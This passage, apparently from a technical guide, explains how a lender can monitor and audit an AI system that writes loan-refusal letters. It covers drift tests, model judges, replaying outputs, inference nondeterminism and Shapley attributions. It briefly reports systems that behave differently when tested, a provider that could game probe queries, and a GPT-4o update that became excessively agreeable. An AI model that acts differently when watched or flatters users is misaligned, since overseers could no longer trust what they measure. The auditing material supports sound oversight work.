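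A long good record also delays the alarm. After 3,000 letters with an error rate of 1 per cent, the total would typically be about a trillionth. If the rate then rose to 3 per cent, the auditor would have to read about 2,300 more letters before the total reached 20. Starting a new test every month avoids this delay, but running twelve tests with the alarm at 20 brings back the problem of repeated false alarms. The lender could raise the threshold to 240, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 240 each month and 5 per cent over the year. Statisticians have also developed detectors for a change at an unknown time. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) shows how to build them from running totals of this kind.

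The guarantee assumes that each letter has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever the auditor found in earlier letters, and that the auditor's verdicts are correct. Suppose a faulty policy edition makes 8 per cent of letters wrong on one day, while the average for the month stays at 0.9 per cent. The month meets the criterion, but that day breaks the first assumption, so the chance of an alarm could exceed 5 per cent.

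Real data can violate such assumptions badly. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), sequential change detectors run on replayed data from deployed forecasting systems raised alarms in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold. The paper recommends counting how often a detector raises an alarm on data known to be clean. The lender could do this with data from an earlier month in which a thorough audit found no problem.

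### Drift tests on systems in use

Drift tests compare recent data with earlier data to detect changes, so they don't require a verdict on every letter as the sequential test does. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common choice for numbers such as income. It calculates the share of applicants who fall below each income in the two periods and takes the largest gap between the shares. For categories such as type of employment, a chi-square test compares the counts.

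With a lot of data, these tests detect differences too small to matter. If the lender compares two months of 40,000 applications each, a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant. The lender should therefore also decide how large a change must be before anyone investigates it.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of threshold in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They monitored 189 endpoints (online access points to a language model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. In each query, they sent the letter "x" and requested a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Before choosing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values fluctuate even when the model has not changed, partly because the provider processes other customers'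 requests at the same time.

For each endpoint, the researchers averaged the values over 24 consecutive queries and compared them with the averages for the next 24. They recorded a suspected change only if the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or just under one a year for each endpoint. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody has confirmed the results. Hourly queries to one model cost about 14 cents a year.

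The lender could run such a test far more often than its weekly comparison of letters on old cases. The test cannot show whether the letters became worse, so the lender should check a sample of new letters after an alarm. The test also works only if the provider returns the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23 per cent of working endpoints did so.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. It uses drift tests and control charts, which plot a weekly figure against limits based on past data. In two cases, the number of runs fell to zero because the algorithm had stopped receiving scans. Someone had changed the scans' descriptions in one case, and the hospital's technical systems had changed in the other. In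 a third case, unusually high use came from one new user who was clicking on the wrong results. Testing the models alone would have missed all three problems, because none was an error in a model's output.

Drift tests are weaker at detecting a loss of accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that as language models began to fail in long conversations, their replies became more alike and stayed coherent. Two automatic measures of quality rose while accuracy fell. The lender's letters could likewise become more uniform because they all give the same wrong reason.

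Waiting for the true outcomes avoids this problem but can take too long. In a simulation with a mental-health model, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that an alarm based on true outcomes came soon after the decline when the outcomes were available immediately. When they were delayed by a month, the alarm did not come within the simulated period of about five weeks. Loan defaults can take even longer to show.

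### Errors by human reviewers and model judges

The calculations so far treat every verdict on a letter as correct. One way to check this is to have two reviewers read the same letters separately. Suppose they read 500 letters. Both mark the same 5 as wrong, each marks another 5 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 485. They agree on 490 letters, or 98 per cent, but on only 5 of the 15 that either of them marked as wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.49 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The lender should find out why the reviewers disagreed on the other 10 letters, since the criterion may be unclear.

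Reviewers should also not see verdicts from each other or from a machine. In *Governance by Evidence*, the human reviewer checked records without seeing the AI system's labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the machine's verdict, which may have biased people towards it.

A language model can read all 10,000 letters and compare them with the score records. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model to label posts was about 15 times as fast as human review and cost less than a tenth as much, with comparable quality. Other measurements are less encouraging, and they show that a judge's accuracy depends on the task:

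- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used one model judge to check whether recommended items really were in a catalogue. Its error rate was 2.3 per cent for films, 7.5 per cent for Yelp's business listings and 21.8 per cent for Amazon products.
- *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) had language models look for outdated statements in a software project. On average, they found between 26 and 50 per cent of the 47 real ones, depending on the model, but 65 to 83 per cent of errors that the researcher had planted. They raised only 8 false alarms in nine runs.
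- Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automatic quality check of an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check reported none.

The models found planted errors more easily than real ones, so the lender's own test with planted letters could overstate how many real mistakes its checking software finds.

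The ordering agent's judge had often recorded the problem. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the step where customers confirm an order. Its scoring form had no category for these faults, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. The lender's form would need a category for wrong reasons, and someone would have to receive the results.

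If the auditor knows how often a judge errs, a formula from medical screening can correct the overall rate:

true rate = (a − f) / (r − f)

Here a is the share of letters the judge flags, r is the share of wrong letters it catches, and f is the share of correct letters it flags. Suppose a model judge flags 4 per cent of the March letters, catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and flags 2 per cent of the correct ones. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6 per cent. Nearly half of the 400 flagged letters are correct.

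To estimate r and f, people have to check some of the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which about 200 checked cases are enough for a result accurate to within roughly five percentage points. This is far too imprecise for a 1 per cent limit. If the lender's judge falsely flags 4 of 200 correct letters, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 5 per cent. The corrected error rate would then range from 4 per cent down to an impossible negative value. In the study of recommendations, three of four corrected rates for films were negative because the estimate of false alarms relied on just three cases. The formula also gives no useful answer if the judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues note, and it treats the human verdicts as the truth.

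The lender would do better to use the judge to sort the letters and have people read some from both piles. Suppose the auditor reads all 400 flagged letters and finds 205 wrong, then reads a random 600 of the 9,600 unflagged letters and finds 3 wrong. That suggests about 48 wrong letters among all the unflagged ones, for an estimated total of 253, or 2.5 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate lies between about 2.2 and 3.5 per cent. After reading 1,000 letters, the auditor can be confident that the lender has missed its target.

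The unflagged pile is easy to neglect because nothing in it looks suspicious. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends a similar check where hospitals let AI report normal X-rays on its own, with radiologists re-reading a random selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when a judge is more reliable for some kinds of letter than others, people can read fewer of the kinds it judges well.

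### Faults that a sample misses

Suppose one letter in 20,000 reveals another applicant's debts. The lender would send about six such letters a year, and a sample of 299 would have a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the lender would have to sample about 60,000 letters, half the year's total. For faults this rare and serious, the lender should have software search every letter for names and figures that do not belong to the applicant.

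Researchers have also tried to study rare failures by making them more frequent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes sampling from an altered model that fails much more often, then reweighting the outputs to calculate the original model's failure rate. In one example, 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures. According to the paper, reweighting can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The lender would also need the provider's cooperation to alter the model.

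A sample from the log cannot include people who never applied. The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2024) listed discouraging people from applying among the possible forms of lending discrimination. If the lender's website told self-employed visitors that they were unlikely to qualify, many would leave without applying. The auditor would need other evidence, such as records of visitors who abandoned the form, or reports from testers who pose as customers and compare what they are told.

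Some systems behave differently when tested. Besides the Volkswagen case, Vadlamani and colleagues cite a 1990s dispute between the software company Pendragon and Sun Microsystems over CaffeineMark, Pendragon's speed test for Java software. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise their one-letter queries and give consistent answers only to those. Letters drawn from the log after the lender has sent them are much harder to manipulate, because nobody knew when they were written which ones the auditor would read. But if the lender announces beforehand which day's letters it will sample, the loan officers may check that day's drafts more carefully.

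## Reconstructing how one output was produced

The lender can use a sample to estimate how many of the March letters gave a wrong reason, but not to find out how the wrong reason got into a particular letter. Suppose the applicant behind application 31847 disputes the refusal in June. The letter gave a short employment history as the reason, although the applicant's debts had lowered the score most. The auditor works backwards from the letter, using the record that the system saved on 12 March.

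### From the record to the cause

The main technique is replay, which means running the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the system to see whether it produces the same output.

| Step | At the lender | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Find the record | Look up application 31847 and check that nobody has altered the entry | Which components ran, in what order and on what inputs |
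| Restore the versions | Load scoring model 7, policy edition 12, instructions revision 31 and language model version 4 into a test copy | Whether the system of 12 March can still run at all |
| Replay and compare | Run the saved inputs and set the new outputs beside the old ones | Whether the output recurs |
| Change one element | Repeat the replay with a single difference | Whether that element made a difference to the output |

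The test copy must not act on the outside world, or the replay might send a second letter or leave a new enquiry on the applicant's credit file. The auditor therefore uses the saved bureau file of 11 March.

The scoring model is the easy part to replay because it makes no random choices, so the same data should give 0.78 again. If the replay gives 0.81, the record is wrong or incomplete. The system may have filled in a missing value before scoring without logging it.

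The letter is harder, because a temperature of 0.2 leaves some of the wording to chance. A single replay could produce a different letter even if nothing had changed. The auditor therefore drafts the letter 50 times under each condition and counts how often it blames employment. These results are invented:

| What the auditor changed | Letters that blame employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 of 50 |
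| Added the policy passage on debts | 4 of 50 |
| Restored the search wording used before 9 March | 5 of 50 |
| Restored the previous standing instructions | 43 of 50 |

The missing passage changed the output, and it was missing because an engineer had changed the search wording on 9 March. The standing instructions had no visible effect, since chance easily explains a difference of one letter. None of these changes affects the refusal itself, which came from the scoring model.

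Changing one element at a time can miss a cause. If the missing passage and a badly written instruction were each enough to produce the wrong reason, correcting either one alone would change nothing, and the auditor might rule out both. Correcting them together would reveal the problem. Shapley values are a systematic way to divide an effect among components that interact. The auditor also can't reproduce the loan officer's original review, because the officer spent six seconds on the draft in March and will read it more carefully in June, knowing about the complaint.

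### Why the same input can give a different answer

A language model often produces different letters from the same input, even with the temperature set to zero. That setting turns off random sampling, so the model always picks the most probable token and should produce the same letter each time.

The cause is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

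*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the varying order of addition to batch size. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, which is larger or smaller depending on how busy the server is. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes because this is faster. The order of addition for the lender's letter can therefore depend on how many other customers' requests arrived at that moment. A common theory was that the order varies because the many processing units on a chip finish at unpredictable times, but a server normally does the sums in the same order when it receives exactly the same set of requests.

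The rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

The company's researchers measured this by sending the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but in a refusal letter, a near-tie between two possible next words could change the stated reason from "debts" to "employment".

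The researchers fixed this by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size, which meant rewriting the three operations in the model that involve long sums. In one of them, attention, ordinary software might divide 1,000 stored items into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts, depending on the load. The new version always uses parts of 256, so 1,000 items become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the fix, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the server was slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved the attention step.

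### Cheaper ways to get repeatable output

Other developers adopted the fix within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for running language models. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this reduced the overhead from about 62 per cent in the 42-second version to about 34 per cent.

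One customer's need for repeatable output still slows everyone else down. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced the whole batch through the slower software and cut the server's output by 56 per cent. The paper proposes generating text at full speed, checking it, and redoing any part that differs from the repeatable result. It also suggests that this slowdown may explain why people mostly use repeatable mode for debugging and verification.

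*CoRun* (2026) instead pads the requests so that the computation always has the same shape. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) fix the shape only for the request that needs protection. In their November paper, one version of this method took less than 1 per cent longer than ordinary batching and was more than twice as fast as the repeatable mode of vLLM, another program for running language models.

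Qi and colleagues also found a cause other than batching. On one type of chip, a request processed alone still gave different texts on repeated runs until they switched off a particular attention routine. In one case, a token's score dropped from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put another token ahead.

Their results support comparing the reasons in the letters rather than their exact words. With ordinary batching, the full text matched in about 53 per cent of comparisons. But in a separate set of 188 requests that asked a model to call a function, changing the batch altered the call in only two.

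Repeatable mode has to be on when the system writes the original letter. If the lender switches it on only afterwards, in June, all 50 replays will match each other but may not match the letter the applicant received. The lender must also keep the same chips and software, because the mode guarantees identical output only on one fixed installation.

### Models behind a supplier's interface

The lender rents its language model from a provider, so it cannot load version 4 itself. It names a version in its request and relies on the provider to run that version with the requested settings.

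The provider may not have applied the settings recorded in the log. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a request to this model that sets the temperature succeeds, but the setting has no effect. A user cannot switch off random sampling in such a model. The model that answers may also differ from the one the user named. The log format proposed in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) has separate fields for the model requested and, if known, the model used.

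Even a dated version name does not identify one fixed system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 codes for six model names, always with the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and no code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of a name's answers. The codes also varied widely for the four names that include a date, which users treat as fixed versions.

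This means that an auditor cannot use the code to confirm that June's replay ran on March's system. It does not show that the model itself changed hundreds of times, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and a new code might reflect different hardware or serving software. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

Models sometimes change in important ways while keeping the same name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. Faults can also affect only some requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16 per cent of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model. If such a fault had affected the letter of 12 March, a replay after the repair would not reproduce the fault.

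### Testing whether the same model is still there

Customers can test from outside whether a model has changed. The one-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues needs token probabilities, which most suppliers do not return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the answers. The user first looks for very short prompts that get more than one answer at temperature zero, which happens when two tokens are almost tied. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. The user then repeats these prompts regularly and raises an alarm when a usual answer disappears or a new one appears.

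The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A supplier's public list of changes confirmed that one of these occurred when the supplier redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents a year for an average endpoint. The method does not work everywhere, as the researchers found suitable prompts for only about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched.

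Such a test detects a change without identifying the new model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) surveys methods that try to identify it by comparing its answers with those of known models. Which models they can identify depends on which ones the tester has for comparison, and they work less well when a supplier substitutes another model for only some requests. Researchers have also trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's characteristic answers. For the lender, the main limitation is timing. If it collected no baseline in March, a test in June cannot show whether anything changed in between.

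Stronger proof requires the supplier's help. In the attestation scheme that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the supplier runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, which signs each answer together with a code that identifies the exact configuration. A change to the configuration would change the code, so a lender that kept the signed code with the letter could prove which configuration wrote it. The lender would still need access to that configuration to replay the output. The researchers note that the necessary key management does not yet exist for AI systems at commercial scale.

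A customer can also lose access to a model altogether. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but that alone does not let customers run them. After receiving notice, the lender should replay the cases behind its open complaints before the model is retired. It could also negotiate access to old versions, or use a model with public weights and keep its own copy.

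### Which step of an agent made the difference

The lender's system always runs its parts in the same order, but an agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps, such as searching for a document, reading it and then calling another program. Changing one of an agent's early steps can alter every later decision, which makes it harder to tell what any one step contributed.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a draft from September, sets out three ways to measure a step's effect. In each, the auditor redraws the step, which means letting the agent choose again under the same rules. The effect is the average outcome after many redraws minus the outcome of the recorded run. The measures differ in what happens to the later steps:

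| Measure | Later steps | Formula for step k |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect with fresh randomness | Decide again with new random numbers | E[Y given a′ₖ] − y |
| Total effect with recorded randomness | Decide again with the random numbers from the recorded run | E[Y given a′ₖ and the recorded u] − y |
| Direct effect | Repeat exactly what they did in the recorded run | E[Y given a′ₖ and the recorded later actions] − y |

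Here y is the recorded outcome, Y is the outcome after the change, a′ₖ is the redrawn action, u stands for the random numbers used in the later steps, and E is the average.

Mahale tests the measures on an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

1. An idle step tosses a coin, and nothing uses the result.
2. A retrieval also comes out as 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. Another idle step tosses a coin.
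4. A tool call copies the retrieval's result if its random number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.9. Otherwise it does the opposite.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval's value and the tool call's value. In the recorded run, the four steps gave 0, 1, 1 and 1. The tool call's random number was 0.77, so the tool call copied the retrieval's value, and the outcome was 1.

If the auditor uses fresh randomness, redrawing the first idle step means running the retrieval and the tool call again with new random numbers. The average outcome is then 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same average and effect. A step with no influence therefore gets the same score as the decisive one, and Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain.

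The auditor can separate the effects of the idle step and the retrieval by reusing recorded random numbers. If the auditor redraws the idle step, the retrieval reuses its old random number and gives 1 again, as does the tool call. The outcome stays at 1, so the idle step's effect is 0. If the auditor redraws the retrieval instead, it gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The tool call copies that result, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the retrieval's effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50.

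To find the retrieval's direct effect, the auditor holds the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5, averaging 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 arose because the retrieval changed what the tool call did.

| Step | Fresh randomness | Recorded randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
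| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

### When a decisive step scores zero

Recorded randomness fails on about one run in ten. On those runs, the tool call's random number is 0.9 or higher, so the tool call gives 0 when the retrieval gives 1, and 1 when the retrieval gives 0. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so redrawing the retrieval doesn't change it, and the decisive step scores exactly zero, the same as the idle steps.

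Yet the retrieval still matters on those runs. Its direct effect is 0.25 in size, but its influence through the tool call cancels it. More replays would not reveal the effect, because the cancellation is exact. Exact cancellation requires the two influences to have equal weight, and of the six weightings Mahale tried, only equal ones gave exact zeros. So although an idle step always scores zero with recorded randomness, a score of zero does not prove that a step was idle.

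The direct effect distinguishes the retrieval from the idle steps on these runs, but it can partly reflect behaviour that is rare in practice. In the run above, the auditor holds the tool call at 1 even when the redrawn retrieval gives 0, a combination the chain would produce only one time in ten.

All three measures also miss a step that always produces the same action. Each redraw returns the recorded action, so the measured effect is zero however important the step is. An auditor should therefore report how often the redraws changed the action, because if they never did, the step's effect has not been measured.

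The answer also depends on what the auditor means by a cause. An earlier rule by Jaineet Shah selects the last step whose effect clearly differs from zero. On 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, while the retrieval had the largest effect with recorded randomness on 52 of them. Shah's rule is meant to find the point at which the outcome became fixed, while Mahale's measure is meant to find the step whose own action made the difference. Either is defensible, but the auditor has to state in the report which one they used.

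These results show how the measures behave on a small chain with a known structure. Mahale also specified a test on a live system to check whether the records companies keep identify the steps that determined a decision, but did not run it because no suitable system was available. Nobody yet knows how often a decisive step would score zero in a real agent.

### What the record must contain

Mahale lists twelve requirements for a record that would support this kind of attribution. The lender's record already meets several of them:

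| What to record | In the lender's record? | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and which output each one used | Yes | Any way to tell what came before the step in question |
| The full inputs and outputs of each step | Yes | Anything to compare a changed run with |
| Outside data as it stood when the system read it | Yes, in the saved bureau file | A replay under the same conditions |
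| How the system generated each random number | No | The effect with recorded randomness |
| The probabilities from which the model chose each word | No | Precision, when a change alters the text that the model reads |
| The chips and software that ran the model | No | A way to tell a changed system from a changed server |
| Which tools are safe to run again | No | Protection against a replay that sends a real letter |

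If the system draws its random numbers from one running sequence, one extra step in a changed run will shift every later number. The auditor would then be measuring the effect of the change with fresh random numbers without realising it. Mahale's solution is to calculate each number only from the case, the step and the repeat number. This takes no extra work if engineers build it in from the start, but they cannot add it afterwards.

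Recording the word probabilities takes more resources than recording any other item, but they are useful when the auditor changes a retrieved passage. The change shifts the probabilities of the next words, so the same random number may select a different word for no meaningful reason. In a simulation with 32 words and 18 per cent of the probability shifted, reusing the number gave the same word 41 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a matching method that requires the recorded probabilities. Reusing the number can work far worse with real language models, which have much larger vocabularies.

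A supplier may also block some replays. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a user edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model wrote in a later turn. An auditor therefore cannot change an early retrieval and keep that later reasoning the same.

No company has yet tried out Mahale's list, and a complete record makes attribution possible but does not guarantee that the attribution is accurate. The record may also not be kept long enough. The EU AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, but logs need only be kept for at least six months, so the logs of what a system did may be deleted years before the documentation that describes it.

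Without the random numbers, the lender cannot establish what this letter would have said if the search had found the passage on debts, but it can estimate the minimum probability that the missing passage caused the wrong reason. In the 50 replays without the passage, 88 per cent of letters gave employment as the reason, compared with 8 per cent when the passage was included. So of every 88 letters that give the wrong reason without the passage, at most 8 would have done so anyway. If the replays reflect conditions in March, the missing passage accounts for at least 80 of the 88, or about 91 per cent, though the small sample makes this figure uncertain. If the provider has withdrawn version 4, the lender cannot make this estimate, and the auditor can report only which components ran and what passed between them, not which one caused the wrong reason.

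## Explaining the output of a scoring model

The replays of application 31847 showed why the letter gave a short employment history as the reason. They relied on an entry in the record that listed debts as the factor that had lowered the score most, and nobody had checked that entry. The lender's software has to derive it from the scoring model, which is harder for some kinds of model than for others.

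### Models that people can read directly

The simplest kind is a points table, which lenders call a scorecard. In this invented one, every applicant starts with 400 points:

| Feature | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Under €2,000: 0 | €2,000 to €3,500: 40 | Over €3,500: 80 |
| Debts | Over €10,000: 0 | €5,000 to €10,000: 60 | Under €5,000: 120 |
| Missed payments | Two or more: 0 | One: 50 | None: 100 |

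Someone who earns €2,400, owes €11,200 and has missed two payments gets 440 points, and anyone with the table can check the sum.

A short list of if-then rules is just as easy to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a three-rule model that uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes. The model predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

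Additive models are more flexible. They replace the steps of the points table with curves:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve for one feature, and g converts the outcome to a convenient scale. An auditor can plot the curve for debts and see how much each further thousand euros lowers an applicant's score. One popular version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns each curve from thousands of small decision trees.

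Some additive models also contain terms for pairs of features, which are harder to read. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports a pair term that rated small loans to people with high salaries as riskier than large loans to people with low salaries. Leaving out all pair terms barely reduced the model's accuracy. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the surfaces these terms produce are often so irregular that nobody can check them against knowledge of the field, even though the model counts as transparent.

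### The case for readable models, and the reply about accuracy

Rudin mainly argues that a readable model is its own explanation. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether their case is one of those. Complexity also makes clerical mistakes more likely. If typists get 1 per cent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of at least one error.

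The usual reply is that opaque models predict better, so a lender that gives them up will refuse more people who would have repaid. Researchers often compare credit models by their AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, a network pretrained on many tables, most of them artificial, with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.750. In a further test on six of the datasets with a default rate of 15 per cent, TabPFN-3 scored 0.783 and logistic regression, the traditional readable method, scored 0.716. Out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, logistic regression would put about 67 more in the wrong order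 than TabPFN-3.

That is a real drawback, but the benchmark did not include any modern additive models. Schwartz and colleagues tested one, an EBM, on loans from the Lending Club platform. They trained the models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The EBM scored 0.674, the opaque XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. An EBM with ten features did about as well as one with all 87. However, the researchers had not tuned XGBoost extensively, and these results come from one dataset. Points tables may also have room to improve. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes tables that were built with the same technique as XGBoost and lost little accuracy in many cases.

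In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains why simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Loan repayment is noisy because people lose jobs and fall ill. The argument is weaker for problems with little noise.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. The lender should therefore build an additive model on its own data and compare it with the current one. If the difference is small, Rudin's argument holds, because keeping the current model would mean accepting doubtful explanations for almost no benefit.

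### Dividing a score among the features

If the lender keeps an opaque model, it needs a feature attribution, which divides the score among the input features. The most common method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

Suppose a simpler scoring model uses only income and debt and has a pass mark of 600. It gives an applicant 560. To explain this score, the lender needs a comparison, so it picks a reference applicant who scores 700. It then puts the applicant's values into the reference record, first one at a time and then together. The score is 660 with only the applicant's income, 620 with only the applicant's debt, and 560 with both.

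The effect of income depends on when it goes in. If it goes in first, it lowers the score by 40. If the debt is already there, it lowers the score by 60. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| | Income first | Debt first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 660 − 700 = −40 | 560 − 620 = −60 | −50 |
| Debt | 560 − 660 = −100 | 620 − 700 = −80 | −90 |
| Total | −140 | −140 | −140 |

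The shares always add up to the whole difference between the two applicants. For any number of features d, the formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features, both fractions are one half.

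The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, reaching 1,024 for ten features and over a million for twenty. SHAP, the most widely used software for calculating Shapley values, therefore estimates them, usually by filling in the missing features from a sample of other people's records. An older tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, collects their scores and fits a simple formula to them. Rudin's objection that an explanation only approximates the model applies most directly to LIME. An exact Shapley value is calculated from the model's own scores, but it depends heavily on the choice of reference.

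### A different reference applicant, a different reason

A second reference applicant earns more than the first but also owes more, and scores 720. Replacing this applicant's income with the refused applicant's gives a score of 610. Replacing the debt instead gives 650, and replacing both again gives 560. Income lowers the score by 110 if it is replaced first and by 90 if it is replaced second, so its share is the average, −100. Debt lowers the score by 70 or 50, so its share is −60.

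The main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to income, although the applicant and the model are the same. Both calculations are correct. The first reference applicant had unusually low debts, which made the applicant's debts stand out, and the second had an unusually high income, which made the applicant's income stand out.

A readable model also has this problem. Compared with full marks in the points table above, the applicant with 440 points loses 120 points for debts and 100 for missed payments. Compared with someone in the middle band for income and debts who has never missed a payment, the applicant loses 60 for debts and 100 for missed payments. The main reason changes from debts to missed payments, but a reader of the table can see why.

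Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They simulated five populations of borrowers and took 400 refused applicants from each. They compared each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, first chosen at random and then chosen for their similarity to the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32 per cent of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula from the simulation changed the leading reason for only about 7 per cent.

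In one case, selected because the change was so large, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. The random group also used 53 per cent on average, so late payment explained all of the difference and credit use explained none. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27 per cent of their credit. Compared with this group, credit use contributed nearly twice as much as late payment.

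The Shapley formula does not determine which group to compare the applicant with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of personal data rarely have a neutral reference point. A random group of applicants who narrowly passed helps explain why other people got a loan and this applicant did not. A group of narrowly successful applicants similar to this one shows what separates the applicant from people in nearly the same position. Either choice is defensible if the lender makes it in advance and applies it to all cases. Staff who can choose afterwards can pick whichever group gives the more convenient reason.

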